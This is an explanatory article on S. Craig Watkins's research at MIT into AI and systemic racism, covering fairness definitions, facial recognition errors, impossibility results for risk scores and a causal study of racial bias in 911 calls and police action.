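# S. Craig Watkins's work at MIT on AI and systemic racism

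## Watkins and the MIT initiative he joined

S. Craig Watkins is a media scholar at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how race and inequality shape the design and use of digital technology. In the 2021–22 academic year he was a Martin Luther King Jr. Visiting Professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was based at the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS), which applies statistics, data science and social science to large social problems. There he joined the Initiative on Combatting Systemic Racism (ICSR), a research programme that IDSS had launched in 2021. Its members use large datasets to study how American institutions, and the algorithms they increasingly rely on, produce worse outcomes for some racial groups than for others.

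Systemic racism is racial disadvantage produced by the ordinary working of laws, institutions and practices, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a suburb's zoning rules may allow only detached houses on large plots, which families with little wealth cannot afford. These rules disproportionately exclude Black families, who have much less wealth on average than white families in the United States, even if nobody on the current zoning board is prejudiced. The idea predates the phrase, and Murray (2024), in *Empowering systemic racism research at MIT and beyond*, traces it to W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote about the Black population of Philadelphia at the turn of the twentieth century. Du Bois attributed unequal outcomes in areas such as health partly to the racist beliefs of white society and partly to racism embedded in its institutions.

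Algorithms are relevant to systemic racism because most of them learn from records of the past. The initiative is based on two points that Fotini Christia, the political scientist who co-leads it, made to Murray: such systems can further entrench racial bias, and they can also help researchers identify unequal outcomes and work out their causes.

### A scholar of media and inequality

Watkins holds a doctorate from the University of Michigan and came to AI from media studies rather than computing. His UT Austin profile, *Craig Watkins*, credits him with six books. *Hip Hop Matters* is about how new technology helped build the hip-hop economy, and *The Young and the Digital* is about how computer-mediated technology affects young people's behaviour and social lives. *The Digital Edge* covers changes in the digital divide, the gap between people who can make full use of digital technology and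 people who cannot. *Don't Knock the Hustle* is about young people who use technology inventively to get by in a precarious economy. The books' common subject is how existing inequalities affect who builds a technology, who receives it and what they can do with it. He has since asked the same question about AI.

When Watkins arrived at MIT, he worked in Texas in the Department of Radio-Television-Film and was founding director of the Institute for Media Innovation, according to *S. Craig Watkins*, MIT's page for his visit. He also directed the racial justice research area of Good Systems, a programme that the University of Texas funds to study the technical, social and ethical implications of AI. His projects there included work on how racial and cultural differences influence people's use of AI devices, and chatbots for people with limited access to mental health services. He also worked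 on algorithmic fairness, the study of formal conditions that a decision system may have to meet, such as equal error rates between groups. He was interested in automated systems that allocate services and resources to the public.

UT Austin announced in *S. Craig Watkins Appointed New Director of the IC2 Institute* (2021) that he would also become director of its IC² Institute on 1 January 2022, halfway through his year at MIT. He succeeded Art Markman, who had led the institute since 2018. At IC², Watkins directs research on AI and health, focusing particularly on underserved populations and "safety net" providers, which treat patients whether or not they can pay.

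IC² Institute's *Staff Organizational Chart* (2026), dated 1 July, still lists him as executive director. His UT Austin profile, as of June 2026, also lists him as the Ernest A. Sharpe Centennial Professor, with appointments in the School of Journalism and Media and in African and African Diaspora Studies. An earlier biography, IC² Institute's *S. Craig Watkins*, and an undated one for Austin Community College's *AI Symposium* named him as one of the principal investigators of Good Systems. The 2026 profile mentions neither Good Systems nor the Institute for Media Innovation, so it is unclear whether he still has a role in either.

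Since the MIT visit, his AI research has centred on health. He was part of a team of social scientists, psychologists and computer scientists that built a prototype chatbot for parents dealing with postpartum depression. He is also a co-principal investigator on a National Institutes of Health grant to study how machine learning might identify risk factors behind the rising suicide rate among Black youth. According to Austin Community College, he has also sat on an advisory group on generative AI for Google.

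### From a town hall to a research programme

The initiative grew out of the protests of 2020. MIT IDSS's *Diversity* page traces it to a town hall meeting on 10 June 2020, just over two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The meeting took place on the day of #ShutDownSTEM, a nationwide call for scientists to stop their usual work for a day and take action for Black lives. IDSS then set up a Task Force on Systemic Racism, which met weekly through the summer, took advice from students and gave the institute's leadership its recommendations in October.

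The task force was assigned to consider both how IDSS should address racism and diversity within IDSS. A standing committee on recruitment and community now handles the diversity work. The research initiative, which IDSS launched in 2021, studies what IDSS calls racially discriminatory processes across American institutions and policy domains.

The initiative's early funding was modest. In the summer of 2020, MIT's president promised $1 million for antiracist research, and the provost's office gave the initiative $150,000 in 2021, according to MIT's *July 2020 progress* page. In spring 2022, the same office set up a separate $1.2 million pool for new research with related goals, and MIT chose seven projects to fund from it the following year. IDSS and its partner, the Sociotechnical Systems Research Center, also ran a seed fund called Combatting Systemic Racism. One $50,000 award went to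 a team that proposed to audit engineering education for ethics, equity and justice, according to MIT Media Lab's *An Ethics, Equity, and Justice Audit and Reimagination of Engineering Education*.

Christia described the initiative's structure in an interview, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *3 Questions* (2022). A steering committee of underrepresented minority faculty from MIT's five schools and its college of computing advises the initiative and spreads its findings beyond campus. Melissa Nobles, MIT's chancellor, headed the committee at the time. Christia co-organised the initiative, and by 2024 she was leading it with Munther Dahleh, the electrical engineer who founded IDSS.

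The research happens in teams that the initiative calls "verticals", each devoted to one sector of society. Policing, housing and health care appear throughout, but the other sectors have varied. Accounts from 2022 mention education, employment, sustainability and gaming, while Murray mentioned social media in 2024. Devavrat Shah, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, leads the policing team, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, from the same department, leads the one on health care. Graduate students and undergraduates do much of the work, and some have come from outside through a summer programme for students from underrepresented groups.

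### Disparity, bias and proxy

What the verticals are trying to measure depends on some distinctions that everyday talk about racism tends to blur.

A racial disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between racial groups. For example, according to MIT IDSS, white individuals in the United States have six times the wealth of Black individuals. This figure alone does not show what caused the wealth gap.

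Racial bias is different treatment caused by race, or by perceived race, when the relevant circumstances are the same. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested a Black man for stealing watches worth almost $4,000 and held him overnight because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to grainy footage from a shop camera. One false match could happen to anybody, but MIT News' *How artificial intelligence can help combat systemic racism* explains that this one points to bias because tests have repeatedly found such software less accurate for people with darker skin. An innocent person with darker skin therefore runs a greater risk of a false match than an equally innocent person with lighter skin.

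A proxy for race is a variable that carries information about race even in data that does not record it. A postcode is the usual example. Because many American neighbourhoods are segregated, a program can often predict applicants' race from where they live, and can treat them differently even if nobody designed it to. Deleting the race column from a dataset therefore does not guarantee equal treatment.

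### Why the initiative looks for causes

Christia gave the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing a statistical reason for the initiative's emphasis on causal analysis. In the United States, race is strongly correlated with class, educational attainment and various attitudes and behaviours. A raw gap between two racial groups therefore reflects the effects of both race and everything correlated with it, and these other influences are extremely hard to rule out.

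A made-up case with simple numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a bank approves 80 percent of loan applicants with high incomes and 40 percent of those with low incomes, and pays no attention to race or to any proxy for it. Three quarters of its white applicants have high incomes, but only one quarter of its Black applicants do. The approval rates are then:

- white applicants: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent
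- Black applicants: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 percent

The disparity is 20 percentage points, even though the bank treats applicants with the same income alike. Conversely, a bank could treat Black applicants worse than white applicants at every income level and still report equal approval rates overall, if the Black applicants were richer on average.

The 20 points may still have something to do with racism. If past discrimination in schools and hiring lowered the Black applicants' incomes, the bank is passing on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere, which is the kind of process the term "systemic racism" covers. So the right comparison depends on the question. An analyst who holds income constant learns whether this bank treats equal applicants unequally, but leaves out any disadvantage that reached the bank through income. Much of the disagreement over racial statistics arises because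 some people think they are answering the question about equal treatment and others the one about overall disadvantage.

Large datasets contain enough cases for researchers to compare people who are alike in many respects, but they cannot make up for circumstances that nobody recorded. Size does not correct bias in the source either. A million records that over-represent one group's offences will produce a very precise but incorrect estimate. Christia therefore said that the initiative would examine how institutions collect their data as well as what the data contain. The policing vertical applied the causal approach by tracing cases from emergency calls to police action.

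Christia also said that the initiative wanted to promote racial justice "beyond de-biasing algorithms". De-biasing an algorithm means altering it, or the data it learns from, until it meets some standard of equal treatment. This may not be enough, because the imaginary bank's rule already meets such a standard by ignoring race, and the gap remains. The initiative's wider aims were to develop tools with clearly quantified social costs and benefits, to set down methods that other researchers could follow, and to work with local governments and with community organisations in minority neighbourhoods. These were intentions in 2022, a year into the programme, and are not evidence that any policy changed.

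Christia treats the existence of systemic racism in American society as settled by earlier social science, and the initiative's stated goal is to change institutions as well as study them. A sceptic may object that researchers with such a goal will find what they expect. Causal methods offer some protection, because a study that examines each stage of a process separately may find no bias at a stage where the researchers expected it. The degree of protection depends on each study's assumptions.

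### What Watkins did there

The initiative already existed when Watkins joined it. MIT IDSS's *ICSR Events* page lists a session on AI in health care from the spring of 2021, before his academic year at MIT began. Christia and D. Fox Harrell, both of IDSS, sponsored him. He was one of nine visiting scholars and professors in that year's Martin Luther King Jr. programme, a record number.

He belonged to the policing and housing teams. In March 2022 MIT News reported that he and the policing team were building models from data on police interventions, responses and race to identify patterns and regional differences in how police treat different populations. He co-authored the policing team's study of 911 calls and police action. He was interested in housing because of its effect on wealth, and told MIT News that housing discrimination contributes significantly to the racial wealth gap.

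MIT IDSS calls Watkins a "key contributor" and credits him with helping to create the initiative's research agenda on systemic racism, bias in AI and the use of big data to bring about structural change. This description comes from the institution that hosted him, and it does not specify which parts of the agenda were his. MIT does not name him as a founder of the initiative or as the head of one of its verticals.

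Watkins gave a talk on designing AI for racial equity on 1 November 2021 and another on AI literacy in schools and society on 25 January 2022. On 27 April 2022, he hosted the panel on home ownership, lending discrimination and technology at the initiative's housing symposium, *Beyond Fairness*. He also spoke at TEDxMIT on AI and the future of racial justice, and discussed policing data and racial profiling on the podcast *Data Nation*.

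### The initiative since 2024

The initiative was active in the autumn of 2024, when Murray reported that it had opened its public data repository and planned for more of its teams to contribute. In April 2026 the MIT IDSS home page still displayed summaries of the initiative's policing and housing projects. This is weak evidence of current work because the text may be old. One summary still describes a housing study as not yet submitted to a journal.

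MIT closed its central Institute Community & Equity Office in May 2025, according to *MIT joins group of research universities in filing amicus brief* in The Tech, the student newspaper. IDSS, not that office, launched and ran the initiative, so the closure does not show whether the initiative has ended. Neither MIT nor any established news outlet appears to have reported in 2025 or 2026 that the initiative has closed, changed its name or started new projects.

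## Why Watkins says fair algorithms are not enough

Watkins wants developers to remove bias from their algorithms, but he thinks an algorithm can pass a fairness test and still leave racial inequality unchanged. He developed this view in talks and interviews that began during his year at MIT. According to MIT Black History's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Racial Justice* (2021), he asked in his December 2021 TEDxMIT talk what counts as fairness "in the context of structural racism". He uses "structural" and "systemic" to mean much the same thing.

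Watkins objects that technical work on fairness treats racism as something one person does to another. *Taking bias out of AI is starting to look like a job*, Biometric Update's summary of the talk, gives shouting a slur as an example of this interpersonal racism. Systemic racism also operates through links between sectors, such as health care and credit. Watkins described one such chain in April 2024 on the researcher Brené Brown's podcast, Unlocking Us: where a family lives affects which schools its children attend, which in turn affects their access to college and jobs. A developer who tests one algorithm at one point in this chain will miss most of it.

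### Historical bias at scale

Watkins starts from the growing use of AI in decisions about policing, hiring, lending and medical care. He told MIT News that new systems can "replicate historical biases at scale". A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants at one branch, but a lender can apply one flawed model to every applicant in the country.

His main example is the 2020 wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit over the stolen watches. According to Data Nation, IDSS's podcast, the Michigan State Police ran the facial recognition search, and Detroit officers arrested Williams on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters.

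Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change of policy. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which officers had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. Walker (2024) counts at least two other Black men whom Detroit police falsely arrested after adopting facial recognition.

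Error rates still differ by race, although the size of the difference depends heavily on the software. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, while some of the search algorithms showed no detectable difference. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police were using to search their national database. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

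Better software would have made Williams's arrest less likely, but Watkins puts much of the blame on the police. As he told the story on Unlocking Us, Williams pointed out that the photograph obviously did not show him, and an officer replied that the computer must have got it wrong. Watkins responds that the people who acted on the match got it wrong. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine over one's own eyes automation bias.

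If police forces search for Black suspects more often, Black people will bear more of the false matches even when facial recognition software is equally accurate for everyone. Walker writes that Detroit police use the technology almost exclusively on Black people, though this is partly because more than three quarters of the city's residents are Black.

### A lender that treats everyone alike

A system can meet a formal fairness test and still pass on inequality already present in its data, as the imaginary bank that looked only at income did. In a second invented example, which also considers repayment and the effect on wealth, a mortgage lender deletes race and postcode from its records and approves every applicant with at least $20,000 in savings.

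| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number applying | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number with at least $20,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 540 (90%) | 270 (90%) |

This lender passes two common fairness tests. Applicants with the same savings get the same answer regardless of race, and approval predicts repayment equally well in both groups. The lender fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Savings are a proxy for race here, but the lender also has an ordinary business reason to consider them.

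The rule then widens the wealth gap. Suppose every approved applicant buys a house and each house gains $50,000 in value. The white group gains an average of $30,000 per applicant (0.6 × $50,000), and the Black group gains $15,000 (0.3 × $50,000). If discrimination a generation ago caused the original difference in savings, the lender has added to the effects of that discrimination without treating anyone differently because of race.

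Watkins's own examples come from hiring and policing. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring model after finding that it favoured men for engineering jobs. Watkins pointed out on Unlocking Us that the model was consistent with how Amazon had hired in the past. He made a similar point about programs that predict crime. They learn from arrests, so they predict who is likely to be arrested, not who is likely to offend. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and a program that learns from those arrests will send police back there.

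### Why a score cannot pass every test

A developer usually cannot avoid the problem by meeting every fairness condition at once, as researchers proved during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the Black ones as higher risk but only 23 percent of the white ones. The program's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims were compatible with the data.

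Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explained why in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people to whom the program gives a 30 percent risk, 30 percent in each group reoffend.
- Balance among reoffenders: people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance among non-reoffenders: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

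They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who reoffend).

Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be a group's base rate. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then:

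FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that is right about the same share of the people it flags in each group, and catches the same share of reoffenders, will wrongly flag different shares of those who do not reoffend. Suppose 80 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend, and it catches 80 percent of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 people where 500 reoffend, it flags 500 people, including 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 20 percent. In a group of 1,000 where 200 reoffend, it flags 200 people, including 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend, or 5 percent. Unless the program wrongly flags no one, equalising these false positive rates would make at least one of the other two rates unequal.

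These proofs support part of Watkins's case. People have to decide which errors matter most, because that choice cannot be derived mathematically. But the proofs take the base rates as given, so they don't show whether a difference between them comes from past injustice, uneven policing or something else. Watkins's claim is about where the base rates come from, so supporting it requires historical and causal evidence.

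### From a model to a change in policy

Even a model that correctly identified such causes would change nothing by itself. Watkins told MIT News that models can inform policy, but that people still have to create it, which takes expertise in policy and advocacy. On Data Nation, he applied this to predictive policing. A city that expects more crime in a neighbourhood can respond with more patrols and street searches, or it can try to change the conditions behind the crime. The same forecast could help or harm residents. When a host asked whether the technology could be a net benefit, Watkins asked, "net benefit for whom?"

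Watkins concludes that computer scientists should not design these systems alone. In a November 2021 seminar, summarised in MIT IDSS's *Designing AI for Racial Equity* (2021), he divided the work into a technical part and a social part. The technical part covers datasets, the rules for managing them, and modelling. The social part includes learning how structural racism works in the particular field and involving people with a stake in the system.

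On Unlocking Us, Watkins described his federally funded study of suicide among young Black Americans. The researchers proposed an advisory board of behavioural health specialists and community members, who could tell them whether their dataset was suitable and whether their predictions would be useful to people working on the problem. Watkins calls this building AI "with rather than for people". It is a sensible way to catch mistakes that programmers would miss, but he did not compare models built with such boards to models built without them.

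On Data Nation in October 2022, Watkins said one sign of success in policing would be that the communities that have suffered most from policing come to trust the system. He hoped that within about five years every police department would consult residents before adopting new technology. Trust is an imperfect measure, because residents may trust a biased system whose errors they cannot see, or distrust an accurate one because of how police treated them in the past. Consultation at least lets them object before the department buys the software.

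Finally, Watkins wants the public to understand AI better. He gave a talk on AI literacy in January 2022, and two months later he told MIT News that a more AI-literate society would be an important way to bring about change. He meant that people should have the information and opportunities they need to understand AI and its effects on them. He also wants stronger data rights. For the mental-health tool he was developing, this meant that users would have complete control over how the tool shared their data and what a care provider could see.

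Literacy is a limited remedy. Even if Williams had known everything about facial recognition, the police would still have arrested him, so in his case it was the officers who needed to understand the software. Data rights can also conflict with testing for bias. If many people decline to reveal their race, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a system treats racial groups differently.

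### Disparities and usable targets

Critics of such arguments often say that a disparity does not prove discrimination. The economist Thomas Sowell, in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), argues that unequal outcomes are normal even where nobody discriminates, because success often depends on several conditions at once and groups differ in age, location and much else.

Watkins's own reply concerns intent. He said on Unlocking Us that he knew of no evidence that large technology companies set out to build discriminatory systems, and that the effects can be just as serious without intent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks racism requires malice, but Sowell's point is about causes. The initiative's own position, that a disparity is a reason to look for causes, is a better reply to Sowell, though Watkins did not give it there.

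Watkins sometimes moves too quickly from a suspicion to a conclusion. He told Brown about a conversation with the chief executive of a large AI hiring company. Its founders had never thought to ask applicants for their race, so the company could not check which racial groups were getting interviews. Yet Watkins said that historical biases were "clearly" affecting who got hired there. Decades of research on hiring make this likely, but without data on race, neither he nor the company could know whether this particular system had such an effect or how large it was.

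Another objection is that "structural" fairness gives engineers no goal they can achieve in code, since they can equalise two error rates but cannot program an end to segregation. Watkins concedes much of this. He told Brown he had not found a solution and was not sure any computational model could handle all the links between sectors. His provisional approach, which the teams at MIT followed, was to isolate one domain at a time, such as housing or health care.

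A more specific answer, which is not Watkins's, is for engineers to search equally effective rules for the one with the smallest racial gap. For the invented lender, a record of paying rent on time might predict repayment as well as savings do. If 550 of the white applicants and 450 of the Black applicants had such a record, using it instead of savings would cut the gap in approvals from 30 percentage points to 10 without making the loans riskier. The switch would reduce the effect of the wealth gap on this one decision, but closing the wealth gap itself would take policy, or perhaps what some researchers call reparative algorithms.

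### Race-conscious design and the "woke AI" order

The most politically powerful objection is that taking account of race is itself unequal treatment. In the 2023 case that ended race-conscious admissions at most American universities, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". If the hypothetical lender required $20,000 in savings from white applicants and only $10,000 from Black applicants, two people with the same savings could get different decisions because of their race.

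Watkins gave two replies on Unlocking Us. One is that a race-blind model may be impossible to build. He cited an experiment by colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, in which a model could identify patients' race from medical images even after the researchers degraded the images and accounted for clues such as body mass and bone density. He inferred that models for lending or criminal justice may also pick up race without anyone noticing. This worry is reasonable, but a medical image contains far more information than a short loan application, and a model that can detect race does not necessarily use it in its decisions.

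His other, stronger reply is that the hiring company had no way to find out whether its system was fair, because it had never recorded race. A person who opposes all racial preferences can consistently support recording race to test a system, since that is different from using race to decide who gets the job. Watkins presented "race aware" models as the alternative to race-blind ones, but he did not say how far race should affect decisions about individuals, which is what his critics care about most.

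The federal government has since sided with the critics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It presents diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and objects to models incorporating concepts such as "systemic racism". One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers.

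In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. An order that month, directed at state AI laws, criticised Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" for potentially forcing models to produce false results. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

The complaint about false results is fair when a developer alters facts to make a group look better represented, but not when a lender counts how many Black applicants it turns down, since that count is a fact. The July order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy and does not set rules for how private lenders or hospitals test their systems. Watkins does not appear to have commented publicly on the order.

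### Generative AI, alignment and regulation

Since 2024 Watkins has spoken more about generative AI, mainly its use in medicine. Silicon Hills News reported that at a health conference in Austin he cited a finding that GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced scans for Black patients than for white ones. He wants AI to augment health workers, not replace them, and has suggested "augmented intelligence" as a better name.

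In AI, alignment usually means getting systems to pursue the goals people intend. On Unlocking Us, Watkins described the alignment problem as a mismatch between what systems do and the values of a democratic society, and said he did not fully agree with how the field defines it. Amazon's hiring model, for example, was well aligned with Amazon's past behaviour, so a developer first has to ask whose values a system should follow. He argued that the people now answering this question often lack the expertise. He does not appear to have stated a public view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

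Watkins told Brown that people would one day look back on putting AI into schools, hospitals and courts without guardrails or policies and ask "what in the hell were we thinking". In October 2025, he told IC² Institute (2025) that even the best medical schools had no clear framework for governing AI in clinical decisions. He warned of hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, and of doctors relying too heavily on AI. But he rejected the idea of an "apocalyptic, jobless future", because he thinks many human skills are hard to hand over to an algorithm. Many of the people his institute consults are less confident. In its annual report, IC² Institute's *The Pursuit of Human Agency in the Era of AI* (2025), Watkins wrote that their most prominent concern was that the need for humans would steadily decline.

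## Tracing racial bias from the 911 call to the police action

Watkins's claim that inequality often enters a system before any algorithm does needs causal evidence. *A Causal Framework To Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, a policing study he co-wrote, tries to supply some. Jessy Xinyi Han, a graduate student at IDSS, was the first author, and her co-authors were Andrew Miller, Watkins, Christopher Winship, Fotini Christia and Devavrat Shah. They presented the study at a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society. They followed cases from a call to 911, the American emergency number, to police actions such as handcuffing or arrest. In New Orleans, the police appeared to treat white people more harshly, which the researchers attributed to the public there reporting Black and Hispanic people too readily.

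### The dispute over police records

The study contributed to a debate about what can be proved from police records. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, the economist Roland Fryer (2019) found that Black and Hispanic people were over 50 percent more likely than white people to experience non-lethal force in interactions with police. Controlling for context and civilian behaviour reduced this gap but did not remove it. He found no racial difference in police shootings.

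Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, objected that such records cover only the people whom officers decided to stop. If officers stop Black people for less serious conduct, the Black and white people they stop are not comparable. Suppose officers see 200 white people and 200 Black people, and in each group 100 are committing assault and 100 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone committing assault, but only the Black jaywalkers. They use force in half of the assault stops and a tenth of the jaywalking stops.

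| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 200 | 200 |
| Stops | 100 | 200 |
| Uses of force | 50 | 60 |
| Force per stop | 50% | 30% |
| Force per person seen | 25% | 30% |

Officers used force on ten Black jaywalkers whom they would have ignored if the jaywalkers had been white. An analyst with only the stop records would still conclude that the police were harsher on white people.

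Knox and colleagues reanalysed police stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored racial bias in whom police stopped implied that they had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. Correcting for it raised the estimate to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent.

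Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, were more optimistic. They considered a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, a researcher can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently had the same report described a person of another race. Answering that question requires an assumption they call subset ignorability, which is that among arrested people with the same recorded circumstances, race does not help predict how the prosecutor would respond to a given description. The assumption fails if, for example, prosecutors see witness statements that researchers lack, and such statements are more common in white people's cases.

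In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied that this assumption holds in police stops only if different biases happen to cancel out exactly. In the example above, the Black people stopped include both assailants and jaywalkers, while the white people stopped are all assailants. Gaebler and colleagues have the better case when a second person decides from a written file that researchers can also read. But when the officer who made the stop also decides whether to use force, Knox and colleagues have the better case, because that officer knows much that is never recorded.

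The dispute continues. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) reanalyzed the New York stops and found a substantial racial disparity in the use of force after allowing for plausible discrimination in stops. But officers who use force readily might also patrol blocks with more minority residents. Even modest differences of this kind could explain the disparity without any officer treating two similar people differently. Leavitt and colleagues showed that census data are consistent with such differences, but not that the differences exist.

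### A model that starts with the report

Han and colleagues argued that both sides had left out whether the person had committed a crime, and how the case reached the police. Their model has six variables:

- U, the context, such as the location and its social and economic conditions
- D, the person's race, which the authors divide into majority and minority
- C, whether the person committed a crime
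- R, whether anyone reported the person
- M, whether police stopped the person
- Y, whether police then took some action, such as using force

Context can affect all the other variables. Race and crime can each affect whether the public reports someone, whether police stop that person and what action police take. A report can lead to a stop, which can lead to police action.

The key assumption is that C and D are independent given U, meaning that two people in the same circumstances are equally likely to commit a crime, whatever their race. Crime rates may still differ between racial groups, because the groups often live in different circumstances. The authors write that "it is the context that makes someone criminal (or not), not their race".

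The authors then define two kinds of equal treatment. Parity in reporting means that the public is equally likely to report people of different races when their context and guilt or innocence are the same. Parity in law enforcement means that police are equally likely to stop and act against people of different races who have been reported, again when context and guilt or innocence are the same.

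The criticism of earlier work is only partly fair. Knox and colleagues have no separate variable for crime, but their thought experiment swaps one civilian for another while holding criminal activity fixed. In *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias* (2020), Knox and Mummolo had also urged researchers to study policing as a multistage process. The new work adds the stage before police arrive, when a member of the public decides whether to call.

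### What an unequal rate implies

Nobody can observe C reliably, so no one can check either kind of parity directly. The authors instead use a quantity that they can estimate, the observational racial disparity:

Δ(u) = P(M = 1, Y = 1 | R = 1, D = majority, U = u) − P(M = 1, Y = 1 | R = 1, D = minority, U = u)

This is the share of reported majority-race people who face police action in context u, minus the same share for reported minority-race people. A negative value means police act against a larger share of reported minority-race people.

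If both kinds of parity hold, Δ(u) must be zero. The proof depends on the odds that a reported person is guilty:

odds of guilt among reported people = odds of guilt in the context × (reporting rate for the guilty ÷ reporting rate for the innocent)

If the key assumption and parity in reporting both hold, the odds of guilt in the context and the two reporting rates are the same for both races. The people reported from each race then include the same mix of guilty and innocent people. If police also treat the guilty alike and the innocent alike, regardless of race, they will act against the same share of those reported from each race. So if the key assumption is true and Δ(u) is not zero, at least one kind of parity has failed.

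To see where the failure might lie, let ξ be the share of reported people who are innocent. Let I be the share of reported innocents whom police act against, and G the same share for reported offenders. Then:

Δ(u) = [ξ_maj × I_maj + (1 − ξ_maj) × G_maj] − [ξ_min × I_min + (1 − ξ_min) × G_min]

Δ(u) can therefore differ from zero because police treat innocents differently by race, because they treat offenders differently, or because the reports themselves contain different shares of innocents. The authors describe three settings:

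- **Airport security.** Everyone goes through the check and almost everyone is innocent, so ξ is close to 1. A disparity then comes mainly from how officers treat innocent people.
- **AI-assisted policing.** An accurate system reports mostly offenders, so ξ is close to 0. A disparity then comes mainly from how officers treat offenders.
- **911 calls.** The reported people include many innocents and many offenders, so any of the three sources is possible. An analyst can isolate one of them only by assuming that the other two are unbiased.

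### How biased reports can make police look biased against white people

Suppose police act against 2 percent of reported innocents and 10 percent of reported offenders, whatever their race. Innocents make up 40 percent of the white people whom the public reports and 60 percent of the Black people. The rates of police action are then:

- white people: 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.068
- Black people: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052

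In this example the police are even-handed, but callers report innocent Black people more readily than innocent white people. That alone produces a Δ of +0.016, which looks like bias against white people.

Counting total police actions can lead to a different conclusion than comparing the rate of action per person reported. Suppose the public reports 600 offenders of each race, along with 400 innocent white people and 900 innocent Black people. Police act against 68 of the 1,000 white people reported and 78 of the 1,500 Black people. The rate is lower for Black people, but because of the extra calls, police have acted against ten more innocent Black people than innocent white people.

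Δ can also be zero when a bias among callers offsets another among police. If police acted against 14 percent of reported Black offenders but only 10 percent of reported white ones, the rate would be 0.068 for both groups.

### New York, New Orleans and Seattle

The researchers linked public records of 911 calls to records of police stops in New York and New Orleans. The study's preprint (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also covers Seattle.

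| | New York, 2018–20 | New Orleans, 2014–20 | Seattle, 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 calls | 19,509,773 | 2,160,679 | 722,863 |
| Police stops | 34,009 | 349,942 | 29,743 |
| Stops that began with a call | 21,130 (62%) | 134,746 (39%) | 16,414 (55%) |
| Calls that led to a stop | 0.11% | 6.24% | 2.27% |
| Usual sign of Δ where significant | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Authors' likely explanation | Police bias against minorities | Public over-reporting of minorities | Police bias against minorities |

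They calculated Δ separately for each police precinct or district, comparing white people with Black people and then with Hispanic people. In New York, most of the statistically significant values were negative at nearly every level of force, while in New Orleans most were positive. Some of the Seattle comparisons, mainly between white and Hispanic people, produced no significant results.

The test covers only cases that began with a 911 call. It leaves out about 215,000 stops in New Orleans, more than 60 percent of the total there. Officers have the most freedom to choose whom to stop when nobody has called them, so an even-handed response to calls would not show that a department was even-handed overall.

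### How far the findings hold up

The study used the police precinct as a proxy for the whole context U, because a precinct tends to have fairly similar neighbourhoods and the same officers. But New York has only 77 precincts, with more than 100,000 residents each on average, and New Orleans has eight districts. If the Black residents of a precinct are poorer or younger than their white neighbours, race and crime may be correlated within it. Δ could then differ from zero even if callers and police were both unbiased.

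Han and colleagues repeated the analysis using census block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents, and got qualitatively the same results. This makes it less likely that differences between neighbourhoods explain the findings, but differences between people on the same street, such as age or income, could still explain them.

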